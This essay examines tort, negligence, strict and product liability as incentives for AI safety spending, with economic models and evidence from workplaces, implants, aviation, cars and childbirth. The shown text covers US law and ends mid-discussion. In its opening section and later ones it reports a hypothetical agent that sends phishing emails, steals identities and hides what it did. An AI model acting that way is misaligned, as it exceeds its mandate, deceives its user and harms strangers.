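# Tort and Product Liability as an Incentive for AI Safety Spending in the United States, the European Union and China

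## How liability gives developers a reason to spend on safety

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. A pedestrian who sues a careless driver brings a tort claim, and so does a patient who sues the manufacturer of a harmful drug. Damages, the money that a court awards, compensate the victim. They also give a company that expects to pay for the accidents it causes a financial reason to prevent them. Economists have studied this incentive since the 1970s, and some legal scholars now want to rely on it to make artificial intelligence safer.

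Developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models and decide how to release them. Deployers put those models to use in a product or task, as a travel agency does when it runs a customer-service chatbot on a developer's model. Some of the hardest cases concern agentic models, or agents, which pursue a goal through many steps, using software tools and acting on computer systems with little supervision. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals strangers' identities and hides what it did. The user was not careless, and the victims never bought anything from the developer. Safety spending includes the money, computing power and staff time a developer uses to make such an outcome less likely, and the release delays it accepts for the same purpose.

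### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person, or plaintiff, has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury the law compensates. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, say a company owes this duty to everyone whose person or property it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.

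To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness caused the loss, not only that the agent did. If the developer carelessly skipped a test, the plaintiff must show that the test would have prevented the injury, for instance because the developer would have seen the result and not released the model. Courts also refuse compensation for harms they consider too freakish or unforeseeable, even when the carelessness clearly caused them.

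Under strict liability, the defendant pays regardless of how much care it took. US courts reserve this rule for a few activities, such as using explosives. According to Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, courts generally require the activity to be both dangerous and uncommon, and they are wrong to require that it be uncommon.

Product liability makes producers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, like a hairline fracture that makes one soda bottle explode. A design defect is a flaw in the blueprint itself. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that is not obvious. US courts apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, but most weigh a product's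 risks against its benefits when judging its design, and they judge warnings by what was reasonable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes this as a drift of "strict" product liability towards negligence. The drift matters for AI because a model's bad behaviour usually comes from how the developer trained it, which is the same for every copy, so the defect is one of design.

Each US state and each EU member state also has its own tort law, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence was then the only kind of tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers in the United States.

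### The economic model

The standard model of accident law is short enough to give in full. The version here comes from a survey by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A developer spends x on safety. An accident then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, though each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h. Society's total cost is the spending plus the expected harm:

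x + p(x)h

The total of spending on care and expected harm is lowest when one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Up to that point, each extra dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and beyond it, each extra dollar prevents less than a dollar.

Suppose an AI agent could cause $2 billion of harm and its developer can choose among three levels of safety spending.

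| Safety spending | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's own cost if it pays for 10% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | $80 million | $80 million | $8 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $20 million | $30 million | $12 million |
| $25 million | 0.5% | $10 million | $35 million | $26 million |

The best choice for society is to spend $10 million, which removes $60 million of expected harm. Raising spending to $25 million would halve the remaining risk, but it would cost another $15 million and remove only $10 million more of expected harm, so the increase is wasteful under the model. Some readers will be uncomfortable that the model gives a dollar of loss the same weight whoever suffers it, and that it allows a 1% chance of disaster when lowering that chance would cost more than the expected harm it prevents.

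Under strict liability with full payment, the developer's costs are the same as society's, and it spends $10 million on safety out of self-interest. If it pays damages for only 10% of the harm, its expected liability, which is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount payable, drops to a tenth. It then spends nothing on safety, because its total expected cost is $8 million without the spending and $12 million with it. The developer spends the $10 million only if it pays for more than one sixth of the harm, or about 17%. If it could choose amounts between zero and $10 million, its spending would fall gradually as its share of the harm fell. Damages would have to exceed one and a half times the harm before it spent $25 million.

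### How negligence can reach the same result

Under negligence the developer pays only if its care was inadequate, so somebody has to say what adequate care is. The best-known answer comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, had anyone been aboard to notice the leak. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P of the barge breaking away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is negligent if

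B < PL

The court held, without putting figures into Hand's formula, that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and it reduced the damages the owner could recover for the sinking.

Economists apply the formula to one precaution at a time. In the illustration, a developer is negligent if it leaves out the first $10 million of precautions, which prevents $60 million of expected harm, but not if it leaves out the next $15 million, which prevents only $10 million. A court that applies the formula correctly sets the standard of care at $10 million. A developer that spends nothing faces $80 million in expected damages. One that spends $10 million owes nothing even if the accident happens, so it has no reason to spend more, and negligence leads it to take the same care as strict liability would.

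Negligence can induce the spending even when developers would pay for a somewhat smaller share of the harm than under strict liability, because meeting the standard removes a developer's whole liability rather than part of it. The $10 million is worth spending once a careless developer would pay for 12.5% of the harm, compared with about 17% under strict liability. Shavell proves more generally that damages under negligence can fall somewhat short of the harm and still induce proper care. If developers would pay for only 10% of the harm, though, the developer in the illustration spends nothing under either rule.

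The weakness of negligence is the amount that courts have to know. For strict liability they need only measure the harm. For negligence they must also work out how far each precaution would have lowered the risk, what it would have cost, and what the developer actually did. Mistakes have different effects depending on their direction:

- If the court sets the standard too low, the developer meets the low standard and stops. A standard of zero gives zero spending and a cost to society of $80 million.
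- If the court sets it at $25 million, the developer complies, because the alternative is to spend $10 million and carry $20 million of expected liability. It overspends. If the standard cost $40 million to meet, the developer would ignore it, spend $10 million and accept the risk of paying.
- If developers cannot predict what courts will decide, they tend to take extra care as a margin of safety. In the illustration the effect is weak. The developer would move up to $25 million only if it expected courts to find it negligent more than three times in four after spending $10 million, and never after spending $25 million.
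- If courts cannot observe some kind of care, they cannot include it in the standard, and negligence gives no reason to take it. Strict liability does.

For AI, the first and last of these look like the main worries. Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, and not whether it should have built such a system at all given the state of the science. In a young field, that could leave out much useful care, including research into new techniques. Ramakrishnan is more confident, arguing that courts can judge a developer's conduct without understanding the inner workings of its model, just as they judge people without examining their brains. In car design cases, they look at the manufacturer's policies, release decisions and overall fatality rates. Common practice also doesn't settle what counts as reasonable. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that tugboat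 operators came under a duty to monitor weather warnings once radio receivers were available, regardless of the custom of the trade, and argues that developers likewise have a duty to act on their own safety logs and risk assessments. Such a duty may also discourage them from compiling these records. This partly answers Weil. Evidence of this kind can show that a developer was careless, but it is much less likely to supply the figure required by the formula, which is how far another month of testing would have lowered the risk.

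### How much of the risky activity to undertake

Suppose a court sets the standard of care perfectly and the developer meets it, but a 1% chance of a $2 billion harm remains. Under negligence, the victims bear that $20 million of expected harm, so the developer can ignore it when deciding how many models to release and how widely.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) was the first paper to develop the point that a negligence rule doesn't limit how often people do something risky. A driver who takes due care owes nothing to the pedestrians he hits, so liability gives him no financial reason to skip even unimportant trips, though each one puts someone at risk. For businesses, the effect works through prices. Careful taxi drivers have no liability costs, so their fares don't cover the accidents that still happen, and people take too many rides. Strict liability corrects both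 the level of care and the level of activity, because the injurer pays for any harm that care doesn't prevent.

Suppose the release in the invented example is worth $25 million to the developer before safety costs, and nothing to anyone else. Even with proper care, it costs society $30 million, so it should not happen. Strict liability would stop it, because the developer would bear the full cost. Under negligence, the developer spends $10 million on proper care, keeps $15 million and goes ahead.

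Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether real courts are this limited. Weil thinks they are, and so favours strict liability for the most advanced models. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with a large remaining risk can itself be a failure of care, and cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no AI developer that had defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. All of them said they had taken reasonable precautions. This suggests that defendants' lawyers consider the unpredictability argument weak, but judges might disagree, and the drug precedent covers an extreme case.

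Ramakrishnan's other objection seems stronger. If the same release also brought $20 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for them, strict liability would still block it, even though society would gain. Shavell's answer is to combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this can work for general-purpose models. Even with a generous subsidy, a developer would have reason to switch off a particular ability, such as writing code that a few users might misuse, if it had to pay for all the misuse and received none of the wider benefit. So the choice between the rules depends partly on whether the uncounted benefits of a release are larger than the uncounted harms.

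All of this assumes that only the injurer can reduce the risk. That assumption fits the phishing example fairly well, but it fits less well when a deployer gives an agent access to its payroll system without checking what the agent can do there. Courts can reduce or refuse compensation to careless victims, and if they set the standards correctly, both sides take proper care. But Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care alone can also get both sides' activity levels right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss.

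### Where the incentive leaks away

In the model, the developer pays damages equal to the harm. In practice, several steps lie between the harm and the payment, and each can reduce the share of the harm that the developer pays for.

1. The victim has to notice the harm and connect it to a model. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe.
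2. Suing has to be worth the money. Shavell gives the case of a certain loss of $100 that a $1 precaution would almost eliminate. If a lawsuit costs the victim $200, nobody sues and nobody takes the precaution. Harm spread thinly over many people has this problem.
3. The law has to recognise the loss. Negligence law covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, so Weil's phishing victims might fail here. Interference in an election may leave no individual with a claim at all.
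4. The victim has to prove fault or a defect, and causation. Courts traditionally require a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the loss. A company that knows it will always stay below that line has no reason to reduce the risk. Courts do relax the requirement at times, especially where the defendant was plainly careless.
5. Damages have to match the harm. Courts sometimes leave out losses that are hard to estimate, and awards for a child's death tend to be low because they depend on distant future earnings.
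6. Several companies may share the bill. Under strict liability, a developer and a deployer that act independently each weigh only their own share. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a party with no exposure at all will tend to underinvest in prevention.
7. The developer has to be able to pay, which it may not be after a very large harm, and payment may come years after the decision that caused it.

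Moderate reductions at a few of these steps can eliminate safety spending. Suppose, in another invented example, that the people who suffer half of the harm sue, half of those claims succeed, and successful plaintiffs recover 60% of their loss. The developer then pays for 15% of the harm. Under strict liability, that share is below the switching point, so the developer drops the safety spending.

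In theory, courts can correct for injurers who escape liability by increasing damages. If injurers pay only one time in ten, multiplying damages by ten makes expected liability equal expected harm again. Punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, can serve this purpose. In the illustration, the award would be $20 billion, which helps only if the developer can pay that much. Defendants also pay their own lawyers, and courts sometimes hold careful companies liable by mistake, both of which raise what developers expect to pay. The share of harm that developers pay for therefore has to be measured, and it may differ a great deal between harm to a chatbot's user and harm to the anonymous victims of an agent.

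### Regulation and reputation

A regulator could also order a developer to spend the $10 million and fine it for refusing. The order applies before any harm occurs, and it works even if no victim would sue or the developer could not pay for the accident. But the regulator must know which precautions are worth their cost, as courts must under negligence. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the developer, which usually knows the most about it.

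Scholars disagree on whether liability or regulation should lead. Weil prefers liability because experts disagree so widely about AI risk that regulators have little to base their rules on, whereas damages depend on the harm that actually occurs. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, because courts handle very large or diffuse harms worst. Both arguments can hold for different kinds of harm. The two tools also overlap. Courts treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence, but usually do not accept compliance as a complete defence. Sharkey points to medicines, where US regulators review a drug before it goes on sale and lawsuits reveal risks that appear only afterwards.

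Reputation affects safety through customers' choices. Shavell argues that if diners knew how likely each restaurant was to poison them, careless restaurants would lose business and liability would be unnecessary. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for it, and standards stay low. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a related problem in a mathematical model of one developer that supplies several competing deployers. The deployers bear the cost of accidents and will pay for a safer model, but the developer may still underinvest because it captures only part of what its safety work is worth to others. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. Strangers, like the people in Weil's phishing example, are not customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere.

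A developer weighing its costs has reason to prevent an accident whether it would lose money through damages or through lost business. In the illustration, it spends the $10 million once it expects an accident to cost it more than about $333 million in total. If damages would come to $200 million, the prospect of losing another $134 million in business is enough. Lawsuits can also cause a company to lose business, because they bring internal documents and decisions into public view. Ramakrishnan cites empirical work which found that the harm litigation does to a company's reputation deters more than the money it has to pay. A company that improves its testing after being sued may therefore be responding to the damages or to the publicity.

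## What happened in other industries when liability grew

In the economic model, a company takes more care when its expected liability rises. Economists have looked for this effect in workplaces, drug companies and medical device makers, but their results are hard to compare because they measured different outcomes. Some studies counted accidents, while others measured research spending or patents, which are rough proxies for safety spending because they include work that doesn't improve safety. Others looked at whether companies stopped selling a product. Withdrawing a product prevents accidents with it, but its users lose any benefit it gave them and may switch to something more dangerous. For example, a developer that blocks its AI agent from handling payments prevents payment fraud without making the agent more trustworthy.

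### Accidents at work and under anaesthesia

Most American employers must carry workers' compensation insurance, which covers injuries on the job regardless of fault. This system is close to strict liability with fixed damages. Each state sets its own benefits, and higher benefits mean higher premiums for employers. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal figures on deaths at work to see whether death rates varied with benefits. They estimated that without workers' compensation, fatality rates would be more than 20% higher. This is a net effect, so the employers' incentive to improve safety outweighed any tendency of generous benefits to make workers less careful (moral hazard).

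Even without this system, employers had a reason to prevent injuries, because workers demand extra pay for dangerous jobs. Viscusi's *Job Safety* estimates that this extra pay totals about $245 billion a year in 2004 dollars. Liability therefore seems to have added to an existing market pressure. The size of the effect, 20%, is less certain than its direction. States with generous benefits may also have had stricter inspectors or different industries, and because nearly every state already required the insurance, the estimate of what would happen without it is an extrapolation.

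Employers can also respond by misclassifying workers, which is cheaper than making work safer. Premiums depend on a job's official level of danger, so a company can save money by classifying a roofer as a clerk. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) used federal accident investigations to identify deadly tasks that fell outside workers' official duties. When states raised benefits, employees earned more for bearing these unofficial risks, which the two economists read as evidence of widespread misclassification. An AI developer could similarly sell an agent as a drafting tool while knowing that customers let it send payments. In other respects, workers' compensation is a favourable setting for liability, because injured employees know whom to claim from and don't have to prove fault, two of the obstacles that an AI agent's victims would face.

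Anaesthesia is the usual example of a medical specialty that liability made safer. American anaesthetists paid very high malpractice premiums in the early 1980s. In the middle of the decade their professional society began to study insurers' files on past claims, and many of the worst injuries turned out to involve patients whose lack of oxygen no one had noticed in time. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986. Deaths and premiums fell in the following years.

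It is hard to say how much liability contributed to safer anaesthesia. Devices that continuously measure blood oxygen were spreading at the same time, a 1982 television exposé had embarrassed the profession, and there was no similar group of anaesthetists without malpractice claims to compare against. The claims files do seem to have helped, because they collected accidents too rare for any single hospital to learn from. AI developers could learn from one another's accidents in the same way if insurers or courts collected the details. But the anaesthetists had a well-defined problem and a machine that detected it, while AI developers have no equivalent instrument that shows when an agent is about to do something harmful.

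### Research spending and the point where it falls

Before economists had good data, Eads and Reuter (1983) interviewed product safety officials at major manufacturers for *Designing safer products*, a study published by the RAND research institute. They concluded that liability influenced design decisions more than other outside pressures did, but that it gave companies only a general reason to be careful, with no guidance on how careful to be or in what way. Interviews can show how a company makes decisions, but safety officials have an interest in stressing whatever makes their department important, and these interviews did not establish how many injuries the design changes prevented.

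The main statistical study, Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s, measuring each company's exposure to liability by what it paid for liability insurance. At the average level of exposure, the ratio of research and development spending to sales was 15% higher than it would have been with no liability. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were responding to suits over defective designs.

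At very high levels of liability, the effect on research became negative. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi 2012) describes a curve in which research rises, flattens and then falls as liability costs grow relative to sales. Past the turning point, research still exceeds what the company would spend with no liability, until liability reaches a second, higher level. A 15% increase at the average means that the typical manufacturer was well short of this second level, though it could already have passed the turning point. Neither threshold can easily be applied to AI developers, which spend heavily on research for competitive reasons and have no comparable record of insurance costs.

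The comparison also leaves the direction of cause uncertain, because companies that do more research may attract more suits. *A Statistical Profile of Pharmaceutical Industry Liability, 1976-1989* (Viscusi, Moore and Albright, 1994) found that drug companies spent about three times as large a share of their sales on research as other manufacturers, and that federal court awards against them in 1986 were ten times as high relative to sales. Viscusi et al. thought that research and liability each affected the other, and their data could not separate research meant to reduce lawsuits from research on new products.

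Viscusi had become more pessimistic by 2012. He argued that courts are harder on unfamiliar risks than on familiar ones, even when the new product is safer, and that very large and unpredictable awards discourage innovation. He accepted a positive link between liability and safety only when liability costs are low. His claim about unfamiliar risks matters for AI because almost every risk of an AI agent is unfamiliar to courts. But part of his evidence is that industries with many patents have high liability costs, which might be because new products cause more harm.

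### Products that companies stopped selling

Lawsuits can drive a product off the market even when the company keeps winning them. In one year, the drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million successfully defending four suits over its Copper-7 contraceptive device. Annual sales were only $11 million, according to Viscusi, so it stopped selling the device. Merrell Dow withdrew Bendectin, then the only approved US drug for morning sickness, after its legal costs had nearly reached the drug's annual sales. It had not lost a case at that point, Viscusi and colleagues report. The withdrawal was probably a loss for patients, since US regulators approved a drug with the same active ingredients in 2013.

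The most detailed study of withdrawal, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), concerns medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, cleared its implant in 1983, but surgeons later found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer. Galasso and Luo count 651 suits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars.

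Suits over silicone breast implants reached other suppliers in the same period. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded that the implant maker promise to cover their legal losses and prove in advance that it could pay.

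Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawals with a simple model. A supplier sells a material at price p, the number of buyers is 1 − p, and each unit sold brings an expected legal cost l. If the material costs nothing to make, the supplier's profit is

(p − l)(1 − p)

The supplier's profit is highest at a price of p = (1 + l)/2, where l is the legal cost per sale. With no legal cost, the price is 0.5 and half of the possible buyers purchase the material. A legal cost of 0.5 raises the price to 0.75, and only a quarter purchase it. When l reaches 1, the most any buyer would pay, the supplier leaves the market. It still earns profits in other markets, so its research continues, but the buyers can no longer develop their products. Because l includes lawyers' fees as well as damages, a supplier that expects to win every case may still leave.

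To test this, Galasso and Luo sorted US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow technical classes. They compared implants with other devices before and after 1990, leaving out jaw and breast implants so that those products' failures would not drive the result. Before 1990, implant classes averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than other classes. If that difference had held, implant classes would have averaged about 1.54 patents a year after 1990, when other classes averaged 2.06. They averaged 0.56 fewer than expected, a shortfall of 36%, and the shortfall grew as more suppliers left. Patenting of the polymers did not fall, even at DuPont.

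The evidence counts against the possibility that patenting fell because patients lost confidence in implants or because implant makers feared being sued themselves. The number of implant operations did not drop noticeably, and patenting fell more at American firms than at foreign ones, which faced the same US courts when they sold there but could more easily buy materials abroad. The lost pacemakers, cardiac catheters and artificial hips and knees were worth an estimated $4.1 billion to $11.9 billion a year. That range is only illustrative, and it leaves out most of the benefit from avoided device failures. The case is therefore strong evidence that liability can lead firms to withdraw, but only weak evidence about how it affects safety.

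Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It exempts suppliers of raw materials and bulk components for implants from liability if they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and their material is not defective. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss a suit early. Courts had already favoured suppliers, as DuPont's record shows, so the Act mainly let them expect to win quickly and cheaply. By 2016 suppliers had used the Act in five cases and won them all. Implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to patenting of other devices within four or five years of the Act. Part of this recovery may have come from implant makers finding new materials and offering suppliers better contracts.

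Galasso and Luo suggest that the same problem could arise in AI. The AI industry is similar in that a few large developers supply a general-purpose input to many small deployers. Some of these deployers would go bankrupt after a serious accident, leaving the developer as the only defendant worth suing. A developer might respond by refusing to serve medical or financial start-ups, even careful ones.

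But DuPont knew little about jaw implants and could not have made them safe by changing its polymer, whereas an AI developer trains the behaviour that causes the harm. An exemption copied from the 1998 Act would remove the safety incentive from a company that could have prevented the accident. Suppliers also lose the Act's protection if they help to test the finished product, so the same rule would give a developer a reason not to test its model in the deployer's setting.

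### Suits against the manufacturer itself

A newer paper by the same economists, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), studies companies sued over their own designs, which is closer to the position of an AI developer. It follows 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020 and examines mass litigation, in which one federal court handles the early stages of hundreds or thousands of similar suits. In the product categories where a company was being sued, its chance of applying to the FDA with a new product in a given year fell by about 40%, from 37% to roughly 22%. Competitors in the same category slowed down about half as much.

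The slowdown continued throughout the litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, and ended around two years after it. It did not spread to the company's other products. Legal advice may be part of the reason, since lawyers recommend caution about changing a product during a lawsuit because a redesign can suggest to a jury that the original was defective. A developer sued over an agent's behaviour might likewise hesitate to retrain the model, even though new copies of a faulty model can go into use much faster than new hip joints.

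Companies kept working on safety, however. During the litigation they filed more safety-related patents, and these made up a larger share of their patents. The share of problem reports that involved injury or death was lower for devices launched during the litigation than for earlier devices, and lower still for those launched afterwards. The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on new products. Galasso and Luo identified safety patents by searching for words such as "safe" and "failure", and they could not calculate a rate of injury because they did not know how many patients used each device. Doctors might also have avoided using the devices on their sickest patients.

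A dangerous product may attract lawsuits and also delay its own successor for reasons unrelated to those lawsuits. The researchers therefore controlled for problem reports and product recalls, and they used the FDA's decision to keep 5.8 million reports of device problems out of its public database between 1999 and 2019. Only the public reports made lawsuits more likely. When the researchers compared devices whose problems were more or less visible, they found a larger slowdown than they had originally estimated. The episode also shows how much liability depends on information. If developers report AI incidents only to a confidential government file, victims' lawyers may never find the cases, and the reports will add little to expected liability.

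### Does liability add anything to markets and regulation?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky, an economist at Stanford Law School, and Shavell argue that product liability often isn't worth its cost. They accept that it can make products safer, raise prices to reflect danger and compensate victims, but they count only the benefits that other systems don't already provide. Customers already avoid products that they know to be dangerous, regulators set standards for cars, drugs and food, and insurance covers many medical bills. Meanwhile, for each dollar that victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. The argument doesn't depend on biased juries or inflated awards. It applies mainly to widely sold products, because customers and regulators notice problems with them.

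For evidence on safety, Polinsky and Shavell cited studies of several widely sold products, which had found no measurable improvement from liability in any of them. Goldberg and Zipursky, two tort law professors, replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They objected that a few inconclusive studies cannot show that liability has no effect on safety. They added that liability lets an injured person hold the responsible company to account, a benefit that accident counts do not measure and that Polinsky and Shavell had left out.

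The objection about evidence seems right, because accidents are rare and have many causes, so a study can easily miss a real improvement. The later findings on medical devices also suggest that lawsuits can redirect research towards safety in an industry that the FDA already regulates. But they don't show whether the improvement was worth the legal costs and the years of delay, which was Polinsky and Shavell's question. The two sides' disagreement about accountability is over what the law is for, so measuring accidents won't settle it.

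The case for AI liability depends largely on who gets hurt. A business whose agent deletes its files can switch to another developer, and widely used chatbots get plenty of public attention, so developers already have some market incentive to avoid harming their customers. Polinsky and Shavell themselves say that the case for liability is stronger when a company harms strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill. Weil's phishing victims are also strangers to the AI developer. As a new technology, AI is also likely to be less regulated, because safety rules often take years to develop, as Galasso and Luo note.

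There is least empirical evidence about victims who are strangers to the business that harmed them. Studies of workers' compensation cover employees, and those of anaesthesia, implants and devices cover patients. These people all had some connection with the business, and usually someone recorded their injuries. Liability to strangers has the better theoretical justification, but the size of its effect on safety spending is much less certain.

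## What happened in other industries when liability was cut

If liability makes companies careful, cutting it should lead to more accidents. American lawmakers have cut liability repeatedly since the 1970s, often because insurance had become expensive or manufacturers were leaving a market. Accidents rose after some of these changes and fell after others.

Part of the explanation is that victims can often prevent accidents too. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) describes a product whose manufacturer pays a share of any loss while the user bears the rest, so each gets only part of the benefit of a precaution. Suppose the loss is $100,000, the manufacturer pays 60% of it, and a $700 inspection would lower the probability of an accident by one percentage point. The inspection prevents $1,000 of expected harm but saves the user only $400, so the user skips it.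 If the law abolishes the manufacturer's liability, the user bears the whole loss and pays for the inspection. But the manufacturer, which would have spent $500 on a design change with the same effect to save $600 in expected liability, now has no reason to do so unless customers will pay more for a safer product. Abolishing liability therefore reduces accidents only if the precautions users add prevent more accidents than the ones manufacturers drop.

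### Pilots of old planes

Before 1994, accident victims could sue American manufacturers of small aircraft over any plane the companies had ever built, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Nelson and Drews (2008) report in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that the industry's liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They blame these costs for a 90% fall in sales of new planes. That seems a lot to attribute to one cause, since the early 1980s also brought a deep recession. As sales fell, the planes in use got older, and Nelson and Drews estimate that this ageing raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. Some pilots turned to homebuilt planes, which have more accidents.

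The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended product liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. About two thirds of the fleet had already passed that age. Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small planes because of lawsuits, soon started again. Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the Act, even though their members would lose the right to sue.

A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so when its liability for the plane ends, only the behaviour of the owner and pilot can change. Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes on either side of the age limit, controlling for model, age and year of manufacture. Once the manufacturer was no longer liable, a plane's probability of having an accident in a given year fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. Planes that turned 18 in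 the years after the Act showed almost the same drop. When Helland and Tabarrok reran the analysis as if the Act had started in 1987, the drop disappeared. Tabarrok later gave the published estimate as 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

Pilots seem to have become more careful. Owners retired old planes sooner, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two thirds from a low level. To measure other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, because the planes in them should be close to a random sample of all planes. Among those planes, the share inspected in the past year rose by 14.5%, and crews wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

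The effect on serious accidents is doubtful. When Helland and Tabarrok split the accidents by severity, only minor ones declined, and these made up 12% of the total. Almost all minor accidents would have had to disappear to produce an 11% fall overall, which they find hard to believe. Owners who can't sue may also have less reason to report a small accident. A narrower comparison, of planes aged 17 and 19, showed a drop of about 15% that was not statistically significant. GARA is therefore good evidence that users respond when they bear more of the loss, but weaker evidence that the Act saved lives. It also can't show whether lawsuits improve the design of new planes, because manufacturers stayed liable for those.

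### Drivers under no-fault insurance

Car crashes often injure people who had no dealings with the careless driver, so they are a closer parallel to an AI agent harming outsiders. Massachusetts introduced no-fault car insurance in 1971, and 16 states had it by 1975. Under no-fault, an injured driver's own insurer pays for the injury regardless of who caused the crash, and the injured driver can sue the other driver only if the injury passes a threshold of cost or severity. Careless drivers therefore pay for less of the harm they cause.

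*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) compared road deaths across US states from 1970 to 1998 to estimate the effect of no-fault laws, which restrict lawsuits over accidents. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, so the paper compared them with states that had compulsory insurance alone. It estimated that no-fault raised road deaths by about 6%, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. Deaths rose more where the law restricted lawsuits more tightly. Compulsory insurance also raised deaths, by about 2% for each percentage point of drivers it led to buy insurance, presumably because those drivers took less care once an insurer would pay.

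Other researchers have not always found the same thing. An early study linked no-fault to more deaths, but a team that reran it with more years of data found the opposite. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new research, counted nearly a dozen attempts to measure how liability affects road safety and called the evidence mixed. Cohen and Dehejia's own estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the years close to each change in the law, although this also left them with much less data.

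The size of the effect is also puzzling, because the family of someone killed in a crash can usually still sue under no-fault. Drivers must have become more careless in general because minor crashes cost them less, even though they still had strong reasons to avoid a fatal crash, including their own safety and the risk of prison. A company whose AI agent steals from strangers is in no physical danger, so liability could matter more to it than to a driver.

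### Doctors, hospitals and the devices they buy

Two common reforms of US tort law, both meant to reduce what defendants pay, seem to have had opposite effects on childbirth. One caps damages for pain and suffering. The other limits joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the full award from any one responsible party. Under that rule, if a doctor and a hospital's nurse both make mistakes during a delivery, the victim can collect everything from the hospital, which has the most money. After the reform, the victim can do this only if the hospital was responsible for at least half of the harm.

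Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, studied births between 1989 and 2001 in states that had changed these laws. Some of the changes increased liability, because state courts had struck down earlier reforms. Caps raised preventable complications by 6% and caesarean sections by 5%. The reform of joint liability reduced complications by 13% and caesareans by 7%. To explain the difference, Currie and MacLeod write a doctor's expected liability roughly as

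λD + (1 − λ)N

where D is the expected cost of the doctor's own errors, N is the expected cost of errors by hospital staff, and λ is the weight on the doctor's own conduct. A cap reduces D, so the doctor has less reason to take care. Reforming joint liability raises λ, so what the doctor pays depends more on mistakes that the doctor can avoid.

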